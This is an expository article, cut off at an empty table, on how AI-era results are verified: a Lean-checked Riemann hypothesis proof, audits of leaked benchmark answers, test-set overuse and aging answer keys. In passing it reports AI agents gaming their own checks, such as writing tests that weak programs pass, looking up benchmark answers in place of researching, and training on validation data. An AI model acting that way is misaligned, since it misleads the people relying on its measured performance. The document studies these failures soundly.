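On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function and, through them, the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after it passed four checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

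| What had to be true | How people confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| The files compile | Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof |
| The proof ends in that statement | Two separate tools compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement |
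| Every step is valid | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers accepted the exported proof |

The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the result. The check therefore did not require trusting the proof's author.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks run at the University of Waterloo. One looked for added axioms, because Lean files can compile even when their author has assumed something without proving it. It found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems rely.

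Five days after the release, another group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels in Rubinstein's test. The six are not fully independent. Two are forms of Lean's own kernel, lean4lean closely follows that kernel's design, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent kernels would be, but an error would still have had to pass nanoda and a checker with a correctness proof.

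### What people still have to read

No checker can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version written for "natural numbers" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this error, because nobody could finish the proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because a checker will accept its proof.

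*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement that was proved. The release also proved the generalized hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, those statements came with the release, so they needed a fresh reading. Rubinstein published them with an explanation of why they correctly express the generalized hypothesis.

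Other projects require much more reading. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked that the library defines one important class of these groups correctly. It also reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did.

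A valid formal proof also doesn't establish that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check does not verify the written reasoning.

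### Which tasks allow a proof

A proof checker can serve as a verifier when people can state the goal formally and the system can supply a proof. This suits mathematics and some kinds of software. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate real-world cryptographic code into Lean, specify what it should compute, and have AI systems prove that it does. Lean's kernel checks the AI's proofs for mistakes, but people still have to trust the specification and the translation.

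Helpful answers, good essays and medical risk scores have no such formal goal. A self-improving agent could prove that its new sorting routine always sorts correctly, but not that its next version will serve users better. If the agent also chooses the theorem, it can pick one that is easy to prove but irrelevant, much as the Atari agents wrote tests that their poor programs could pass.

Many programs fall in between. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a language called Cedar for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every case for the model, but only a sample of tests checks that the production code matches it.

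## Audits of benchmarks whose answers leaked

Unlike Lean's kernel, most benchmarks need an answer key, and investigators have found leaked answers to many of the widely used ones. They have had more trouble measuring how much the leaks raised scores, because a system that memorized an answer might also have solved the problem without the leak.

### How answers get into training data

SWE-bench draws its tasks from public software projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already resolved. Their change, called the reference fix, came with tests, and a model passes if its own change satisfies those tests. The reference fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so a developer who collects public code for training will probably collect some of them, even without downloading the benchmark.

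Benchmarks can also leak through reworded copies of their questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They searched 1% of the text from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages. One model found the passages closest in meaning to each benchmark question, and another judged which of them posed the same problem. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

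Developers try to remove test questions from training data, but their filters mostly look for identical runs of text. No filter tested by Spiesberger and colleagues removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Filters can miss exact copies too. Olmo 3's training data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

The 100% figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds, because duplicates are defined broadly. A training example counts as a duplicate if it poses a more general version of the task or supplies the idea needed to solve it. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise in programming courses. A model that learned this from ordinary code has learned some programming, but we can then infer little from its MBPP score about how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

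Private benchmarks can leak through their owners. The software company Cursor tests coding agents on CursorBench, whose tasks, according to Epoch AI, come from real sessions with Cursor's programming tool. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its own code had accidentally gone into the model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor said the exact impact was unclear. Cursor left the model's CursorBench result out of its announcement and removed the code from the training data for future models.

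Developers sometimes train on a public test set deliberately but describe it incorrectly. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model, first said that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the training had also included the public test puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on, so they did not depend on the leaked puzzles.

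### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published that February, reports two investigations, one into the tests and one into leakage.

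OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description included only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

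The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody rechecked the other 362. Auditing tasks that o3 failed is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept incorrect work, since o3 would have passed those tasks.

These faults are separate from leaks. A test that is too strict lowers the score of a model that works honestly, while a leaked answer raises the score of a model that has memorized it. Leaks matter most on these strict tests, because a model that has memorized the reference fix can supply names and details that other models have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, which involved the web software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that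 the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that this parameter may have been introduced around Django 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. Still, passing a task like this is a reason to suspect a leak, as it is with the unpassable cases that Wahi plants in test suites.

For the second investigation, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task:

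1. GPT-5 received the task, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. It could change its approach after each reply.
2. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained.
3. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.
4. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

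GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix when given little more than a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that each model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI does not say how many tasks this happened on, so the result does not show how much of the benchmark leaked.

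In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the extent of the leak. They had people split each task description into small pieces, reveal them to a model one at a time, and look for correct details that the model had not yet received. Each model tested produced such details for more than 65% of the 500 tasks, and part of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The higher figure is less certain because it includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows the project well can sometimes guess from part of a bug report.

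### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection from Scale AI. SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, but when OpenAI tested models for memorized material, it found much less than for SWE-bench Verified. No model produced a complete reference fix.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after less than five months, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

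The second audit began with all the tasks, not only those that one model had failed. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. In one review, software agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. The engineers were also more likely to find tests that let incomplete work pass. They named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

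OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which of them other developers use. On SWE-Bench Pro, its GPT-5.4 had scored 57.7% in the spring, compared with 77.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. However, the engineers' higher count suggests that OpenAI's pipeline didn't exaggerate the faults, and the published examples from SWE-bench Verified are specific enough for anyone to check.

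OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of faulty tasks, not leakage. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% (587 tasks) must pass at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must pass at least 105. Overly lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but by either count too few tasks have mainly that problem to explain them all. The model must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them.

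The same arithmetic applies to SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 469 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI had found no fault, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones, which OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Either OpenAI's description was too strong, or the model relied partly on memory, or both.

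### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web may find the answers during a test, even if none of them were in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with six sets of mostly medical questions, many of which appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. They distinguish three kinds of leak: the agent's search returns links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, the agent opens a page with the question but not the answer, or it opens a page with both.

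They needed a different method to detect each kind. They compared links with a list of known sites, measured the longest run of words that a page shared with the question, and had a language model decide whether the page also gave the answer. Against human labels on one set of questions, the language model caught 83% of the pages with answers and had no false positives.

Only pages that contained the answers reliably helped. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research was right 8% of the time in the turn before it found such a page and 90% of the time in the turn after. When its searches merely returned suspicious links, it did better than usual on four sets of questions and worse on two. A search engine can return a link to an exam site in response to an ordinary medical query, so these links are doubtful evidence that the agent was looking for the benchmark,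 though Wang and colleagues treat them that way.

Restricting an agent to a respectable source doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

Developers have found similar cases in their own results. On March 6, 2026, Anthropic lowered the scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. According to Anthropic's corrected *System Card* (2026), an improved detection program had found 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had answered through "unintended solutions". Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The team's score fell from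 86.81% to 86.57%. The program also found three cases in the best single-agent run, and Anthropic marked those answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

The simplest unintended solution is to come across a page that discusses the question and gives the answer. An agent might also recognise that a question belongs to a known benchmark and search for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the research. Earlier tests could create further leaks if a website turns its visitors' searches into public pages, because one agent's queries, and any guesses in them, can then appear in a later agent's search results.

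Blocking known sources of leaked answers does not stop leaks from sources nobody has discovered. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had a language model read every record of the agent's work, and had people check the suspicious ones. An improved detection program later found three cases this process had missed.

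### What recalling an answer proves

If a model reproduces an arbitrary detail that it could not have worked out, such as a programmer's exact comment, then it has almost certainly seen that material. This doesn't prove that it used the memory when it took the test, or that it would have failed otherwise. The effect on the score is

f × (a − c),

where f is the share of questions whose answers leaked, a is the system's accuracy on those questions, and c is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. Tests of recall help to estimate f. The hard part is c, because it describes something that did not happen.

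The table applies the formula to Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp and to Tongyi Deep Research on two sets of medical questions. The first set is MedMCQA, a large collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the second is 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For MedMCQA, there are two reasonable estimates of c.

| Questions | Share with leaked answers (f) | Accuracy with the leak (a) | Accuracy without it (c) | Points added |
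|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.9% | 100% | 73%, measured by running the questions again | 0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 24% | 95% | 84%, its accuracy where it found only suspicious links | 2.5 |
| MedMCQA | 24% | 95% | 72%, its accuracy on all the questions without web search | 5.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 100% | 0%, the lowest possible value | 2.0 |

The MedMCQA estimate more than doubles depending on what the agent would have done without the leak. The BrowseComp estimate is the most reliable because Anthropic measured c directly. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, it would have estimated the effect at 0.9 points, almost four times its actual estimate.

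Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam at up to 4%. This is about the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on the questions where no suspicious links appeared (20.8%). The comparison assumes the two groups of questions are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers added at most two points.

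Leaks can also be very common yet have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked pages can hardly have added more than two points. But the 97% may itself be inflated if the model's training data included the same questions.

### Measuring the effect of a leak in training

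Researchers audit these benchmarks by leaving out the questions they suspect leaked, changing the questions, or training models with and without the leaked material. They cannot simply remove a memory from a trained model and run the test again, the way Anthropic removed web pages and reran its test.

Anthropic checked for memorised solutions when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a version covering several programming languages. A language model compared each submitted solution with the reference fix and estimated the probability that it came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler rule flagged copied comments. If any attempt by any compared model looked memorised, Anthropic removed the task for all of them. At the filter's main setting, 8% to 15% of each benchmark was removed, and Claude Mythos Preview's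 lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original lead was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Copied solutions therefore explain little of the lead. But the method only detects memorization that shows in the finished code. A model that remembers which file contains the bug can skip much of the search and still write its own fix. Comparing two models is also a poor way to measure how inflated each score is, because a leak that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

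Chen and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of familiarity by disguising the projects. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 percentage points for three models. It fell by 14.4 points for a fourth, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the descriptions made almost no difference.

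To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. This is useful evidence, but if the score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that a test this small could miss.

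Leaked answers also don't account for all of the drops of 6 to 14 points. A human programmer who knew Django well would slow down if somebody renamed everything in it, and knowing Django is a real skill. In one Django task the agent needed 217 actions with the disguise and 37 without it, but submitted the same fix both times.

Changing the questions tests more directly whether a model has memorised the answers. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. People then altered 100 of the questions or charts so that the answers changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. If they had relied heavily on memorised answers, they should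 have scored lower, unless the altered questions were easier. A hundred questions are too few to rule out an effect of a few points.

Controlled training gives the clearest evidence that leaks can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model with seven billion parameters that was trained on ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar number of ordinary examples. The model with the leaked benchmarks got nearly half the questions wrong even though all the answers were in its training data. A third model, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and none of the benchmarks, scored 61.2%.

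Leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote four reworded versions of every question in one half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. These made up 5% of the examples in the training data of three models. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without the reworded questions. The formula above does not account for this indirect benefit, and neither does any method that only removes the questions a model has memorised.

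The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. On ZebraLogic, reworded questions made little difference, but one way of rewording them lowered scores by more than eight points. Even on MuSR, one model's apparent gain was partly due to the comparison model getting worse during training.

For some benchmarks, none of these methods is practical. Anthropic found that many of the images in MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks, were in its training data. Most of the questions were hard to rewrite as variants of similar difficulty, and the charts and figures that were easiest to change were not typical of the whole test. Anthropic could not estimate how much the leak had helped Claude Mythos Preview, so it did not report a score.

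## How much repeated use has inflated scores in practice

In the worst case, adaptive reuse of a test set can greatly inflate scores, even if none of the answers leak. Researchers have measured the actual inflation by testing existing models on data not used to choose them. They found little inflation in image classification and Kaggle competitions, but people had guided most of that work. Results for automated searches, which can try hundreds of candidates, are more mixed.

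### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

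Such a drop could happen because the models adapted to the old test images, the new images are harder, or the new sample is unlucky. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so bad luck can explain only about one point.

To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If reuse were to blame, later models should have lost more, since their designers had longer to adapt them to the old images. In fact they lost less. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images was approximately

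1.11 × (accuracy on the old images) − 20.2.

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%. A 20-point improvement on the old test corresponded to an improvement of about 22 points on the new one. AlexNet, an early network, lost 12.5 points, while the best model in the comparison lost 10.7.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could restore the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. The comparison can't rule out a small effect of reuse, because later models might be more overfitted but also better at hard images, which would partly cancel out.

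### Thousands of submissions to one leaderboard

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder new images. Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard scores, and a private part, which determines the winners. Participants see no private scores until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

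Among competitions scored on accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247, and about 249,000 public cases. Even if participants had learned only whether each submission was accepted, the worst-case formula would have allowed errors of up to 22 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error. Participants saw actual scores, for which the formula gives no useful limit. Yet the public and private scores were nearly the same, even among the top tenth of submissions.

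In most of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. The organisers of one had not split the data at random, and the other four had very little data, such as a public set of 90 cases or brain recordings from seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting. In one popular competition, the leaderboard overstated the accuracy of the top submissions by about one point. They suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

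The later analysis *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that public and private scores differ on average by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This seems less reassuring, but the measure ignores the direction of the difference. If one participant's score falls by 5% and another's rises by 5%, the average difference is 5% even though scores are not inflated overall. The figure also includes competitions whose private data came from a later period.

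### Why similar models wear out a test set more slowly

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain part of the gap between theory and practice by the similarity of the models. If two models have error rates μ₁ and μ₂ and make their mistakes independently, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂).

For 66 ImageNet models, this formula predicts an average of 62%. The actual average was 85%.

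Chance can separate two models' scores only on cases where one is right and the other is wrong. If two equally accurate models are both right or both wrong on a share η of cases, the difference between their scores on n cases has a standard deviation of √((1 − η)/n). In the earlier example, developers keep whichever of 100 candidates scores highest on 1,000 cases, although each is right 70% of the time. If η is the same for every pair of candidates, the winner's average score is as follows.

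| Cases on which two candidates match | Average score of the winner | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent mistakes) | 73.6% | 70% |
| 85% | 72.2% | 70% |
| 97% | 71.0% | 70% |

The shared errors that make one model a poor judge of another also let a test set be reliably reused more times. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, with a one-point tolerance and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models chosen in advance. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when earlier scores guide the choice of later models, if the possible models fall into few enough groups of similar ones.

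Automated search can produce similar models too. When Mania and colleagues used it to find good network designs on CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen designs matched on 97.5% of images. They would have matched on about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. But this evidence comes only from image classification, and an agent that worked like Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst could still overfit badly.

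### Automatic tuning on small datasets

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step. A tuning program tries many combinations and keeps the one that scores best on validation data, which is set aside for making such choices. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed records of such searches to see how often a later choice was worse than an earlier one.

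Overtuning occurs when a search's final settings do worse on test data than settings it had chosen earlier. Relative overtuning measures this loss as a share of the best improvement the search had achieved. Suppose the first settings give a test error of 20%, a later choice reaches 15%, and the final choice has 16%. The search has lost one of the five points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the final settings are worse than the first ones.

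Excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance, about 60% of runs had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with settings worse than the ones they started with. One collection of runs had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their runs.

These searches chose settings at random or from a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not influence later candidates. The losses came from picking the luckiest candidate, which is the milder problem in theory. Schneider and colleagues also examined two programs that use earlier scores to choose what to try next. These programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller.

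More data reduced overtuning, and so did averaging the validation score over several splits of the data. The detailed analysis used datasets of 500 to 5,000 cases. With 500 cases and a single split, only 100 were available for validation, so luck had a large effect.

### AI research agents

AI research agents write and train machine-learning models with little human help. MLE-bench, a common test of these agents, gives them 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent usually submits the version with its best validation score, and researchers compare that version with the one that would have scored best on the hidden test.

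According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing by hidden test scores instead of validation scores raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Such gains overstate the harm done by relying on validation scores, because choosing by hidden test scores also benefits from luck on that test.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated whether overfitting caused the gap. When agents split the data and calculated validation scores themselves, as is usual, performance peaked early and then declined. In the alternative setup, the researchers fixed the split for the whole run, hid the validation answers, and had a separate program calculate the scores. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that the agents outperformed across 30 competitions.

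| Who calculated the validation scores | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| A separate program, on a fixed hidden set | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The separate program reused its hidden set throughout the search, but choosing the final version with a second set that the search had never used was only marginally better. The difference should have been much larger if the agents had overfitted the hidden set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame the earlier decline on unreliable measurement, including lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores. Like the Atari agents that wrote their own tests, these agents had earlier controlled the evidence about their own work. The researchers changed the split, the access and the scoring together, so the experiment can't show which change helped most.

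Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, also found a large gap without adaptive reuse. When an agent made a series of attempts, each with no knowledge of the others, the version with the best validation score ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best available. In a continuous session of the same total length, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that an agent in a single session keeps the same validation procedure, so its scores are easier to compare.

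They then ran several agents at once on 14 competitions. The figures are again percentages of human entries beaten.

| Arrangement | Chosen by validation score | Best in hindsight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents that could message one another | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

The best model from three separate agents was better than the best model from one agent, but the three agents' validation scores were worse at identifying it, so most of the advantage disappeared. The uncertainty ranges for the two setups overlap heavily.

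Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested score reuse more directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Agents based on Claude spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on each of eight datasets. They saw validation scores but not the validation cases, which numbered between 5,000 and 50,000 for most datasets. Performance on a further set of unseen cases closely followed the validation scores. The agents did at least as well when told only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

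Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of successful strategies. They summarised the agents' methods in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summaries to new agents that had the training data but no validation data. The new agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of validation cases. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, allowing an error of 19 points with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases.

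The agents could overfit when they had the validation cases themselves and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen cases. Often the agents had trained on the validation cases, which is leakage and not just reuse of scores. Some of these experiments also used small or deliberately mislabelled datasets, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

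As in human competitions, repeated use therefore seems to inflate scores only mildly when agents make hundreds of attempts, see only scores, and have thousands of validation cases. These experiments don't show what would happen after hundreds of thousands of attempts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### When the best models all score alike

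A benchmark can lose its value for comparing models even if its scores are accurate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this loss, called saturation, in 60 language-model benchmarks. Let s₁ be the highest score, s₅ the fifth highest and n the number of questions. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n).

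The index is close to 1 when the top five scores differ little relative to the uncertainty in the denominator. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of at least 0.7 as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the benchmarks met that threshold.

That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual measure of uncertainty divides by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the top-ranked and fifth-ranked models score 90% and 88%. The index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With n in place of √n, the two-point gap is about 4.5 times the uncertainty and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues found that this change keeps the benchmarks in much the same order but leaves only 18% of them in the same saturation category.

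A study of 60 benchmarks found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private ones, and it rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. That rejection is too strong, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been highly saturated, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit from keeping tests private.

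The evidence on age is also weak. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues still call age a strong predictor, because it had one of the most consistent effects in a model that included many benchmark properties. The other consistent predictor was the number of questions, which is already part of the index.

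A test may be saturated because the top models have mastered the task, because its answers leaked, or because it has too few questions. The index measures only how close the top models' scores are, so it can't show which cause applies. A test on which five models all score 40% would also count as saturated.

### When rankings survive

Every ImageNet model scored lower on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Their original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so most differences between them were much larger than the effects of chance, and the harder images lowered all the scores by similar amounts. The order was less stable among the top models, which had nearly equal scores. The model originally in fourth place came first, and the original leader came third.

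Rankings in Kaggle competitions can change considerably without any overfitting, because many participants have almost the same score or because the new data favour different models. In a competition to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen every June in earlier years. Bönisch and Losaria report that when sales did not rise in June 2016, some of the top 100 teams fell far down the ranking, while others rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

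A self-improving agent's acceptance gate must determine which of two often very similar versions is better. This is easier when both are tested on the same tasks. If two equally good versions get the same result on 97% of 1,000 tasks, their scores will typically differ by only about half a point by chance, even though each score may be more than a point from its true value. A two-point lead in a single comparison is therefore good evidence of a real improvement on that kind of task, but it is weaker evidence if it is the largest lead among hundreds of candidates.

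## Checks that age as the world changes, and systems that change the world they are checked in

A test that nobody has leaked, overused or tampered with can still become inaccurate, because facts, websites and patients change while the test stays the same. Some systems also cause these changes. For example, when a medical risk score prompts successful treatment, the outcome it predicted doesn't happen, so the prediction looks mistaken.

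### Answer keys that are out of date

SelfAware, a set of questions released in 2023, lists China as the most populous country. The correct answer is now India, so a model with up-to-date knowledge is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues looked for such cases in five well-known sets of factual questions (*When Benchmarks Age*, 2025). They had a language model pick out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the answer keys and eight models' answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, the best informed of the eight. The last column, calculated from the others, gives its loss over the whole benchmark.

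| Benchmark | Year | Questions whose answers can change | Share of those with an outdated key | Share of those where a current answer lost the mark | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
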